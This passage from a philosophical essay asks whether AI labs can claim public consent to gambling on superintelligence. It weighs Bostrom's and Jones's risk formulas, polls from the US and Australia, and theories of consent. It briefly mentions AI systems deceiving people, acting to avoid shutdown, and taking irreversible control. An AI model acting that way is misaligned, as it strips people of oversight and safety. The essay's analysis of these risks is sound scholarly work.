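With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and years equally good before and after the launch, the limit is the same 97%. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would be almost 99%.

### What the 97% depends on

The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom also considers a success that adds only 20 years, perhaps because superintelligence fails to stop ageing. The average person would then have 60 years left instead of 40, and the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

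It also matters how much people care about the distant future. Someone who discounts at 3% a year cares about 3% less for each year she has to wait, apart from the chance that she will be dead by then. If her chance of dying is the same every year, her remaining life is worth 1/(m + ρ) years instead of 1/m, where ρ is her discount rate. At 3%, the 40 years she has now count as about 18, and the 1,400 years count as only about 33. The highest risk she should accept is

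x = 1 − (m₁ + ρ) / (m₀ + ρ) = 1 − 0.0307/0.055, or about 44%.

At 5% it is about 32%. Most of the extra centuries are so far away that she gives them almost no weight.

People may also value extra years less when they already have many, even if they don't mind waiting for them. Bostrom says few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He allows for this with a curve that economists have fitted to people's choices about health, in which L years of life are worth roughly L to the power 0.74. On that curve, without discounting, someone with 40 years left should refuse a coin flip between immediate death and 80 years of life, but accept one between immediate death and 103 years. I suspect plenty of people would refuse the second coin flip too.

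The table applies Bostrom's formulas to the choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumptions | Highest chance of universal death worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Success gives 1,400 years, and every year counts the same | 97% |
| Success gives 60 years, and every year counts the same | 33% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount | 44% |
| 1,400 years, 5% discount | 32% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discount, life afterwards twice as good | 72% |
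| 1,400 years, 3% discount, extra years worth less and less | 35% |
| 60 years, 3% discount | 15% |

All of these limits are above 10%, and most are above the 25% at the top of Amodei's range. If humanity had to choose between now and never, many people who cared only about how long they lived would have reason to accept a risk as large as the ones lab leaders describe. This counts in favour of step 3.

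But the formulas also assume that the new medicine reaches everyone. Suppose the farmer in Peru discounts at 3% and thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of ever receiving it. Without it, she would live the 40 years she already had left. She should then accept a risk of at most 7%. She might be too pessimistic about access, but the formulas can't show whether she is.

### Waiting for a better surgeon

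A heart surgeon who offered a patient an operation this afternoon or no operation ever would be leaving out the most obvious alternative. Bostrom doesn't leave it out. In his next model the world can wait while safety research makes superintelligence less dangerous. Waiting costs lives, because people die before they can benefit. It is still worth waiting another year if the extra safety work saves more people, on average, than will die in the meantime. The two are equal when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

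p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If the risk is already below p, Bostrom's advice is to launch.

Suppose safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, so that a 20% risk becomes 18% after one year. Then r is about 0.105, and p, the highest risk at which people should launch, is about 19%, down from 97% without the option to wait. A world facing a 20% risk today should wait about eight months, and one facing 50% should wait about nine years. If safety research cut the risk by only 1% a year, waiting would achieve so little that people should launch at any risk up to 69%. If it halved the risk every year, they should wait until the risk was about 3%, which would take less than three years starting from 20%. This is why Bostrom finds that long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety research is fairly slow but not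 hopeless.

When a launch can be delayed, larger benefits raise the acceptable risk only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and safety improving by 10% a year, under his formulas launching immediately is never best if the risk is above about 34%, however wonderful life afterwards would be.

The model also makes waiting look more harmful than it is. For simplicity, Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years into a 2.5% annual chance of death. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the people alive. Most people die old, so a population with decades left on average loses relatively few people in the next few years. If we use 0.8% in the formula and keep safety improving by 10% a year, the limit falls from 19% to about 6%. The limit would rise as people alive today age and their death rate increases. Still, a world facing a 20% risk should wait for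 years rather than eight months.

In his more elaborate models, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have a real AGI system to study, then slows after they have solved the easier problems. His advice in that case, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop AGI quickly and then pause, often for months or a few years, before deploying it widely. He also lets researchers test the system during the pause and launch only when the results are good enough. This works only if whoever controls the system is willing to stop when a test goes badly.

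He also has practical worries about pauses. A badly timed one might drive the work underground or into the military, or become permanent by default. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its head start to work on safety, although competition leaves little room for this. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, but the 97% figure still doesn't apply, because it assumes there is no chance to wait.

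Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates how much a delay might reduce the risk of catastrophe, which he defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan, an economist, models a lab that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and safety research. He takes his starting numbers from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In the model, a lab going at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it first puts everything into safety and then develops the same models up to a year late, the chance falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

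If loss of control killed everyone, cutting the risk from 75% to 8% would save about 5.5 billion lives on average, while a year's delay would lose about 60 million. Both of Gan's risk figures rest on guesses, and he stresses that nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. His 8% assumes the lowest research productivity at which the plan still works as promised. If safety research were less productive than that, a year would not be enough.

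Humanity might also get some of the cures from narrower AI systems or ordinary research, without building superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that a treatment for ageing would change his results considerably. If we became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, by which time it would be much safer. But he doubts death rates will fall so quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then time to spread around the world.

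He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, though the likelihood matters a great deal. Suppose narrower systems could raise the average remaining life to 200 years. Someone who discounts at 3% should then accept at most a 12% risk to reach 1,400 years, compared with 44% without that gain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes delaying superintelligence worldwide. The paper acknowledges that this would mean giving up some beneficial AI and would open some paths to authoritarian rule, although it judges that risk to be greater on the present course. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how many of the benefits would still arrive.

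### How much risk is more money worth?

The labs promise prosperity as well as longer life. OpenAI, for instance, lists "universal prosperity" among its principles. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has worked out how much risk prosperity alone could justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper published in a journal the following year, he imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use, and asks how long people should keep it running.

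Jones's answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. He puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average yearly consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six. The ratio rises as people get richer, because another year of life becomes more enjoyable while another dollar adds less. They should stop taking the risk when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10% / 1%, or 10.

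How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, a doubling of income is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. People would then have to become about 55 times richer before the ratio rose from 6 to 10. At 10% growth, this would take 40 years, by which time the chance that AI had killed everyone would be about one in three. When γ is 2, extra money loses its value faster, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a risk of about 4%. When γ is 3, the risk worth running is about 2%. In later slides, Jones (2025) explains the drop with the example of a fourth flat-screen television, which nobody needs.

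The results are just as sensitive to the size of the risk. If the AI had a 2% chance of killing everyone each year instead of 1%, people should stop when the ratio reaches 5. It is already 6 in the United States, so they should never switch the AI on, even if γ is 1.

Jones prefers values of γ above 1, partly because he finds it unappealing that people with a γ of 1 or less would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited wealth. With a γ of 3, even unlimited wealth is worth at most a 2.6% risk. If he is right about γ, the promise of prosperity can't justify a risk near the 10% that Hubinger fears.

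Longer life can justify much more risk. In a second model, Jones supposes that AI brings a single, immediate risk of extinction and, if all goes well, halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. This raises the highest acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% with a γ of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with a γ of 3. The increase is large because people are now trading one chance of dying for another, and an extra year of life remains valuable even to someone already rich. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that the case for a large gamble depends on curing disease and ageing, and that it is far weaker for a lab that can promise only faster growth.

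People could also reduce the risk before taking it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. In most of the cases he considers, this would justify spending at least 1% of GDP every year on making AI safer, even if future generations counted for nothing. Someone might therefore think the gamble is worth taking only if that much is spent on safety.

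### Whose attitudes go into the formula?

A computer scientist may know far more than the farmer in Peru about how likely a disaster is, but he doesn't know how much she cares about the year 2090 compared with next year, or how much she would give up for a small chance of a very long life. The calculations depend on both. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% lowered Bostrom's limit from 44% to 32%, and raising γ from 1 to 2 lowered Jones's from about 33% to 4%.

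This is awkward for the public-consent argument. In step 4, the lab infers that people would agree to the gamble from the claim that it is good for them. But whether it is good for them depends on how they feel about time and risk, so the lab needs to know at least some of the public's views before it can do the calculation that was supposed to replace asking them.

A defender can reply that researchers have already measured these attitudes. Bostrom takes his curve for extra years of life from studies in health economics, and Jones takes his value of life from estimates of how much people will pay to avoid small risks. This is a sensible way to begin, but someone's willingness to pay for a safer car is weak evidence of whether she would accept a one-in-ten chance that she and everyone she knows will die this year. A lab would need evidence about choices much closer to the one it wants to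 make. Surveys could at least begin to provide it.

If the lab doesn't collect that evidence, it is likely to rely on its own leaders' attitudes to risk. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, his research institute at Stanford, Jones points out that entrepreneurs who design AI "may not have the average person's risk tolerance". He expects risk tolerance to vary among the public too. People on low incomes, for example, have more to gain from faster growth, so they may reasonably accept more risk than people who are already comfortable.

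The lab could also say that people don't understand their own interests. Bostrom admits in a footnote that what is prudent for people may differ from what they say they want, because they may be wrong about their interests or too embarrassed to say that they want to live for centuries. But he also lists reasons that don't involve error. People may think AI is more dangerous than he assumes, or an old woman may prefer a slower pace because she loves her grandchild. To set aside people's answers, the lab would have to show that they came from a mistake. Otherwise it would be replacing people's values with its own.

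### What the life expectancy figures leave out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström makes this charge against Bostrom, arguing that most people care about much more than the length and quality of their own lives. If you asked an ordinary person what risk of an AI apocalypse she would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he says, she would be more likely to find the question absurd than to name a percentage. He thinks it would be paternalistic to tell her that her real preferences match Bostrom's calculation anyway. Häggström doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects the kind that offers people radical life extension along with a 95% chance that everyone dies. He chose 95% because in some of Bostrom's cases it is best to launch immediately even at that risk.

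Bostrom does discuss people's concern for one another. A grandfather may want to wait for the sake of his grandchildren, who have time to spare, while they may want to hurry for his. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out, which is plausible if the only thing at stake is how long each living person survives. But his argument doesn't cover a grandfather's wish that his grandchildren have children of their own, or that somebody be around in 300 years to read the books he loves. These are wishes of people who exist now, so even a person-affecting view could count them, if it counted what people want as well as how long and how well they live.

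Leaving out future generations has a strange result, which some of Bostrom's readers have pointed out. He notes that his probability of doom can also be read as the share of humanity that dies, so a 10% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 10% of people. If a lab drew lots, killed one person in ten and gave everyone else 1,400 years of life, almost everyone would be horrified. Yet this lottery would leave billions of people to carry on humanity, while the gamble has a 10% chance of ending it. Anyone who cares even slightly about what comes after us should prefer the lottery, other things being equal.

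Bostrom has replied that setting out to kill people may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These points may explain why the lottery seems so terrible, but they don't explain why the end of humanity should count for no more than the deaths of the people alive at the time. Jones ends his paper with a similar warning that his models treat the two risks as equal, while many people feel that extinction is worse and would accept less risk than his figures suggest.

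Caring about the future doesn't always favour caution. Jones found that if people barely discount the future, and AI halves the death rate for every later generation as well, then a risk of about 90% can be worth taking. But here too, the alternative to the gamble is never having the longer lives. If humanity can reach them later and more safely, people who care about future generations have a strong reason to wait. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that when we count everyone who might ever live, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

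The formulas also treat death as the worst possible outcome. Bostrom observes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, and argues that people could therefore tolerate an even higher chance of building one, plausibly up to 100% on his assumptions. But survivors might have no say over anything that mattered to them, or be treated cruelly by whoever controlled the machines, and some people would consider that worse than dying. A person who thinks so should accept less risk than the table suggests, and how much less depends on her values.

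Bostrom has warned readers not to take 97% as an acceptable level of risk. He means only that, on the simplest assumptions, launching would raise average life expectancy if the risk were below that level. He also writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The misreading is understandable, since he headed his table of limits "Acceptable AI-risk". Häggström thinks Bostrom is protecting himself by publishing a case for haste that he can later describe as just one perspective. I think this is too harsh, because philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully share. But a lab that quoted the 97% in its own defence would have to leave out Bostrom's warning.

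Häggström's other complaint is that Bostrom says "not a word about consent". Häggström thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. Bostrom has answered that he aims to help whoever makes the decision, and that in the surgery example the patient presumably has the final say. That is a good answer, but it makes the comparison much less useful to a lab. Heart surgeons, like labs, know more about the risk of death than the people who would bear it, and they still ask their patients before they operate.

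## What do people say when they are asked?

Step 4 of the public-consent argument, that people would agree to the gamble, is partly a prediction about what the public would say if a lab asked. Since 2025, pollsters have asked many thousands of people related questions, mostly in the United States and Australia, and most of the answers are unfavorable to the labs.

### Superintelligence now, later or never

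The poll closest to the question came from the Future of Life Institute, which also organised the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results of online interviews with 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks and can improve themselves. They also read that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

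Thirty per cent of respondents said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34% wanted it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Sixteen per cent wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and another 16% fell somewhere in between. People were slightly more favourable to "expert-level AI", which is roughly what OpenAI calls AGI, but 17% still said never and 40% wanted a halt until it was safe and controllable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

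A lab can't count the 34% who would accept superintelligence "only once it is safe" as consenting to the risk, because they rejected going ahead while a chance of catastrophe remains. The lab could more reasonably object that the option of waiting didn't mention the harms of delay. Someone who picks it may not be thinking about the people who will die of cancer in the meantime.

### How fast, and who decides

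In the same poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. Slowing down gets less support when people have to choose among priorities. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over through YouGov's online panel in November and December 2025, and asked what should happen to ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest. Only 27% put slowing it down for safety among their top three choices, compared with 47% for making companies legally liable for harm and 44% for putting safety before growth.

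Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults in late June 2026 how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. The figures had barely changed in a year. But "daily life" covers chatbots and job applications, so we can infer little from these answers about people's views on superintelligence.

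In two surveys about who should make decisions about AI, people ranked AI companies below experts and government. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of people trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution listed. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, and independent experts got 43%. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll ranked the companies fourth among those who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, behind scientific organisations and government regulators.

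### How much risk people would accept

The labs' case depends on a trade between danger and benefit, and few pollsters have asked people about such a trade. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes an exception, a 2025 survey of 933 Australians by Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives.

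That is far more cautious than Bostrom's formula, which gave limits of 15% to 33% for 20 extra years, without counting any benefit from solving climate change. Anyone who turns down a 1% risk for those benefits would presumably turn down a 10% risk for them too. So a lab that offered the same benefits at the level of danger Hubinger describes could hope to persuade at most half of these people.

Noetel gives no figure for how much risk the other half would accept, and an average would not settle whether the public consents. If half the public would accept no risk and the other half would accept 20%, the average would be 10%, which could be mistaken for consent to a 10% risk even though half the public would refuse it.

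Four in five of Noetel's respondents would also support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. On Bostrom's way of counting, the ten-year delay could be a mistake. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting the risk by 4.5 percentage points saves about 370 million lives on average. But at today's rate about 620 million people die in a decade, and if superintelligence would have saved most of them, the delay would lose more lives than it saved.

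The 80% who chose it anyway may not have believed in the cures, or may not have been thinking about them. In that case, a defender can say they might change their minds if they took the benefits seriously. Or perhaps they care about things the formula omits, such as there being people in 300 years. The survey can't show which explanation is right, and the lab needs to know.

A reader of Häggström's newsletter told him that they would take a 1% risk of extinction for the chance that everyone could live a good life of 1,000 years, would think seriously about 20%, and couldn't see why most people would refuse. Häggström answered that ordinary people would find the calculation crazy, and that somebody should at least ask them "before we set the world on fire". The reader proposed a study and warned him not to take the result of a referendum for granted. The Australian survey resembles that study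 but offered 20 years instead of 1,000. A much larger benefit might well change some answers.

### Do people want to live for centuries?

How many answers it would change depends on how much people want the promised benefits, and many want cures. In Anthropic's survey, 48% of Americans put curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI, from a list of 17. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

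But only 58% called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 22% called it a bad one. The two questions concern different kinds of AI, so some of the drop may come from fear of the more powerful kind. Still, among the best-informed quarter of respondents, the share fell from 91% on the first question to 55% on the second. The drop matters because Bostrom's largest numbers come from stopping ageing, not from curing particular diseases.

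Older research also suggests that many people have doubts. In 2013 Pew asked about 2,000 American adults whether they would have medical treatment to slow ageing and live to 120 or beyond. Fifty-six per cent said no and 38% said yes, yet 68% thought most other people would say yes. The respondents misjudged what other people wanted, which should worry anyone who has to guess what the public wants.

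A defender can reasonably reply that people who hear "120" imagine 30 extra years in a nursing home, while Bostrom is promising them the health of a 20-year-old. When Yolanda Donner and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Americans for a 2016 study and told them to assume good mental and physical health, most wanted to live to 120 or beyond. So many people probably do want a much longer life if they would be healthy, but that doesn't mean they would accept a risk of everyone dying to get it.

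### How far to trust the polls

Small changes in a question can greatly change the answers. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 45.4% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, while 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse. But 69.5% also agreed that it would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 59.4% that it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed.

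*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed people who publish in the field, using three versions of a question about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a chance above 10%, IFLScience reports.

Some questions also suggest an answer. In 2023 YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause in AI development, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and then asked them about the proposal. YouGov suspected that this wording mattered, so it tested it against two others.

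Many respondents have also thought little about the subject. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 44% had used AI tools minimally or never. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. People who really expected AI to kill them would surely rank it higher. Perhaps those who called extinction likely feel that they can do nothing about it, or perhaps they only meant that they were worried.

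If opinions are this thin, the polls are weak evidence that the public has refused the gamble. Polls showing support would be equally weak evidence of agreement, so the thinness of opinion doesn't help a lab that claims to know the public would say yes.

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, summed up the poll his institute sponsored by saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5% wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, so his 95% includes people who would leave it to normal business processes and people who weren't sure. The institute has encouraged independent researchers to run more such surveys, which is sensible.

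The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) said that "most" people think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, though its own figure was 46%. Noetel, too, used his results to argue for regulation. Anthropic's finding that 15% of people trust AI companies is more believable, because the company sells AI and has little reason to invent such a low figure.

The largest gap is between these samples and humanity. Americans and Australians together make up less than 5% of the world's population. They are also much richer than most people, and Jones expects attitudes to risk to vary with income. Nigerians or Indonesians may not answer like people in Ohio, and they might be keener on AI. A lab that wants to rely on their enthusiasm would need to ask them, and the farmer in Peru, about extinction as well as growth.

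### Would informed people say yes?

A defender can accept all of these numbers and still keep step 4 by reading it as a claim about what people would say if they understood AI. The best evidence for this comes from inside a lab. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, including the economist Jones, give the full results in *The AI expectations gap* (2026).

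Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median growth forecast for 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, so the groups seem to differ mainly in how capable they think AI will become.

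If the staff are right, the public underestimates what it stands to gain, and a defender can reasonably expect some people to become keener as they learn this. But people who underestimate AI are also likely to underestimate the danger. An AI that can make a Nobel-level discovery in biology is also harder to control and more useful to someone who wants to design a plague. Hubinger has seen what his colleagues have seen and is still afraid of superintelligence. Sacher and colleagues compared what the two groups expect, so their results don't show what risk either group would accept.

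The Future of Life Institute's poll bears on this more directly, because Bryson Gillette tested respondents with 16 questions about what AI can already do. The table compares respondents who got at least 12 right (24% of the sample) with those who got 8 to 11 (61%) and those who got fewer (15%).

| Answer on superhuman AI | High score | Middle score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop it never, or only once it is safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |
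| In between | 13% | 16% | 20% |
| Develop it through normal business, or as fast as possible | 13% | 15% | 23% |
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop it | 79% | 65% | 48% |

Here the people who knew more wanted more caution. But two of the test items covered AI's abilities to deceive people and to act to avoid being shut down. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous is more likely to get those right, so part of the pattern may come from the test itself.

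People who work with AI, or who call themselves experts, are more supportive of unrestricted development. In the same poll, 52% of those who work in AI or machine learning supported it, as did 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge. Heavily regulated development was still the most popular approach among the AI workers, so some of them supported both. AI workers know more than most people about how the systems work, but they are a small part of the sample and many of them earn their living from AI, so it is hard to say how much of their enthusiasm comes from knowledge.

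A survey on another subject helps separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about AI that could feel and perceive. The two groups gave similar forecasts of when such systems might exist, but 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build them, compared with 17% of the researchers. Different forecasts therefore don't explain the gap, though the groups did differ on some other factual questions, such as how dangerous such AI would be.

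The right way to test the defender's claim is to inform people and then ask what they think. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample, give them balanced briefings and time to question experts and one another, and then survey them again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one with Meta in 2023, with about 1,500 people in four countries, but they discussed how chatbots should behave. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a smaller exercise at Harvard, in which researchers surveyed the audience of a public event on extinction risk before and after it. Before anyone spoke, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, while the median AI researcher in the 2024 study had said 5%. These people had chosen to come, so their answers, even after the event, are weak evidence of what people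 who would have stayed at home would think.

If a lab believes informed people would agree to the risk, it could pay now for a deliberative poll run by an independent body, with Noetel's trade-offs in the questionnaire. The poll would cost far less than training a model.

### Does using AI count as agreeing?

A defender of presumed consent may point to what people do rather than what they say. More than a billion people use AI voluntarily, many of them every day, and the public would surely stop if it were as frightened as the polls suggest. On this view, people who use AI know the risks and tacitly consent to them.

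People's behaviour is often better evidence than what they tell pollsters, and the popularity of AI does show that people find it useful, which supports part of step 3. But the diner has seen the price, while most people who ask ChatGPT to fix a cover letter have no idea that, by some accounts, they are agreeing to a chance of extinction. Nobody can tacitly agree to something without knowing that their conduct would express agreement. Even those who do know could be agreeing only to today's chatbot, whose dangers Hubinger himself calls low, and not to its successors.

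The surveys also show that using AI doesn't always mean approving of it. About 6% of Americans use AI every day both at work and at home. Anthropic found that these people trust AI companies more than other Americans do and are less inclined to slow development down, which helps the defender's case. Yet 74% of them want the government involved in regulating AI, compared with 71% of Americans overall. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews with Claude users in 159 countries, found hope and alarm within the same people. An Israeli lawyer who used AI to review contracts was afraid of losing the ability to read without it. People may also use a technology because they feel they have to. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. A worker who expects that has a good reason to learn to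 use AI, whatever she thinks of it.

The journalist Sigal Samuel made the more basic objection in a 2024 Vox essay. Using a product is not informed agreement to a risk, and this risk falls just as heavily on people who don't use the product. Someone who orders oysters can accept the chance of food poisoning for himself but not for the people at the next table. Even if all of AI's billion users had read Hubinger's warning and agreed to the risk in writing, about seven billion other people would not have agreed to it.

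We can't say those seven billion people agreed by staying put, either. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by remaining in its territory. He compared it to saying that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, although someone carried him aboard asleep and he could leave only by jumping into the sea. The farmer in Peru has even less choice than that man, with no way to leave at all.

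## Whose consent counts when people disagree?

Suppose 60% of well-informed people around the world said in a fair survey that they would take the gamble. A lab could then say with some truth that the public agreed. But the 40% who said no would face the same chance of dying as those who said yes. Step 4 of the public-consent argument, that people would agree, treats the public as one person with one answer.

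### A dying man and a healthy child

People would disagree about the gamble even if they all wanted the same thing. For example, a man of 80 whose cancer will probably kill him within a year and a healthy girl of eight in the same rich country might both want to live as long as possible. A lab could launch superintelligence today, with a 20% risk of killing everyone, or it could first spend five years on safety research that cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, to about 12%.

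The man should hope that the lab launches now, because he will almost certainly be dead before a delayed launch. Launching now gives him an 80% chance of a cure, assuming that superintelligence can provide one. The girl has less than one chance in a thousand of dying in the next five years, so she loses almost nothing by waiting. She should hope that the lab waits, because the delay cuts her risk of dying in a catastrophe by eight percentage points.

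Their interests differ even if the choice is between now and never. On Bostrom's assumptions, with a 3% discount rate, the man should accept a risk of up to about 97%. The girl can count on nearly all of the next 70 years, so she should accept only about 10%. The 44% limit for someone with an average of 40 years left is too low for him and too high for her.

A surgeon could offer the man a dangerous operation and leave the girl alone, but a lab has to choose between them.

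### A veto for everyone

A patient can refuse a treatment that every expert recommends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that requiring informed consent lets a single non-expert veto some interventions, even against the will of many other people.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that requiring informed consent doesn't work for projects that affect many people at once, and Häggström applies his argument to AI. A veto for everyone would stop almost every large project. But if people don't have a veto, Hansson thinks we shouldn't call the result informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

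Hansson also objected that people who give or refuse consent are answering yes or no to somebody else's plan, when they might have preferred to help choose between several. The farmer in Peru might want AI that diagnoses crop diseases and no superintelligence, or she might want superintelligence in 20 years. If a lab only asks whether she accepts the gamble, she can't give either answer.

A lab's defender may use Hansson's argument to reply that if no large project has ever had everyone's informed consent, it seems unfair to blame a lab for not having it. This is a good reply, but a lab that relies on it can no longer claim the public's consent, and has to justify the risk in some other way to the people who say no.

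The defender can also argue that the dying man hasn't agreed to wait, and that if the girl can veto a launch, he should be able to veto a delay. The usual answer is that consent governs what other people may do to us, and cancer, not the lab, is killing him. He has a strong claim to help, but that doesn't ordinarily entitle anyone to expose a child to a 20% risk of death.

### Railways, vaccines and aeroplanes

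Much of the technology that made people richer and healthier also endangered some of them without their agreement. Trains killed people who weren't passengers, factories poisoned their neighbours, and vaccines protect many people but harm a few. Most of us are glad that those people had no veto, so a defender of the labs can ask why the rules should be stricter for AI.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses an ordinary risk of this kind, faced by Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. He is one of ten million people who each have a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being injured by debris from an aeroplane, so we can expect about ten injuries. Debris hits Jeb, and he loses an arm. Most of us think airlines may fly anyway. The philosopher Rahul Kumar, whom Endörfer quotes, thinks they may do so if they take proper care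 and anyone they injure can claim compensation.

The risks of railways and vaccines were mostly like Jeb's: small for each person, and most people survived to enjoy the benefits and demand safer versions. The companies also didn't always rely on guesses about what the public would accept. Britain's early railway companies needed an Act of Parliament, and Parliament rejected the first bill for the Liverpool and Manchester line in 1825 before passing a second one the next year.

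Häggström finds a closer precedent in the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and concluded that this was very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test. Similarly, when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote in its technical report that the model was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources on its own, but that "further research is needed" on these risks.

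Neither gamble ended in disaster, but a lab would be taking such risks repeatedly. Häggström points out that if people accepted Aaronson's limit of 2% for one new model, every lab could claim the same 2% for each later model. After 35 models at that level of risk, the chance that humanity had gone extinct would be more than half.

### What a reasonable person would accept

MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, takes the point of view of a central decision maker who must judge how safe is safe enough. He doubts that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency will help much. He thinks consent is the most promising justification, but says nobody can get actual consent from large numbers of people. He therefore asks what a reasonable person would agree to, and describes three models of consent. The models that could do more to justify central decisions are also more controversial.

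A lab faces the same trade-off. Everyone accepts that signed forms can express consent, but the lab can't collect eight billion of them. It can easily claim that an imaginary reasonable person would agree, but the dying man and the healthy girl could reasonably want opposite things. To get a single answer, the lab has to decide how old and how ill its reasonable person is.

In *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis* (1986), MacLean is mainly concerned with public agencies. He notes that legislation set up most of the agencies that decide on risk, but not to do whatever they please, and he asks how even they can appeal to the consent of the governed. A lab has no mandate from legislation, so it is in a weaker position to appeal to it.

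### Rights and compensation

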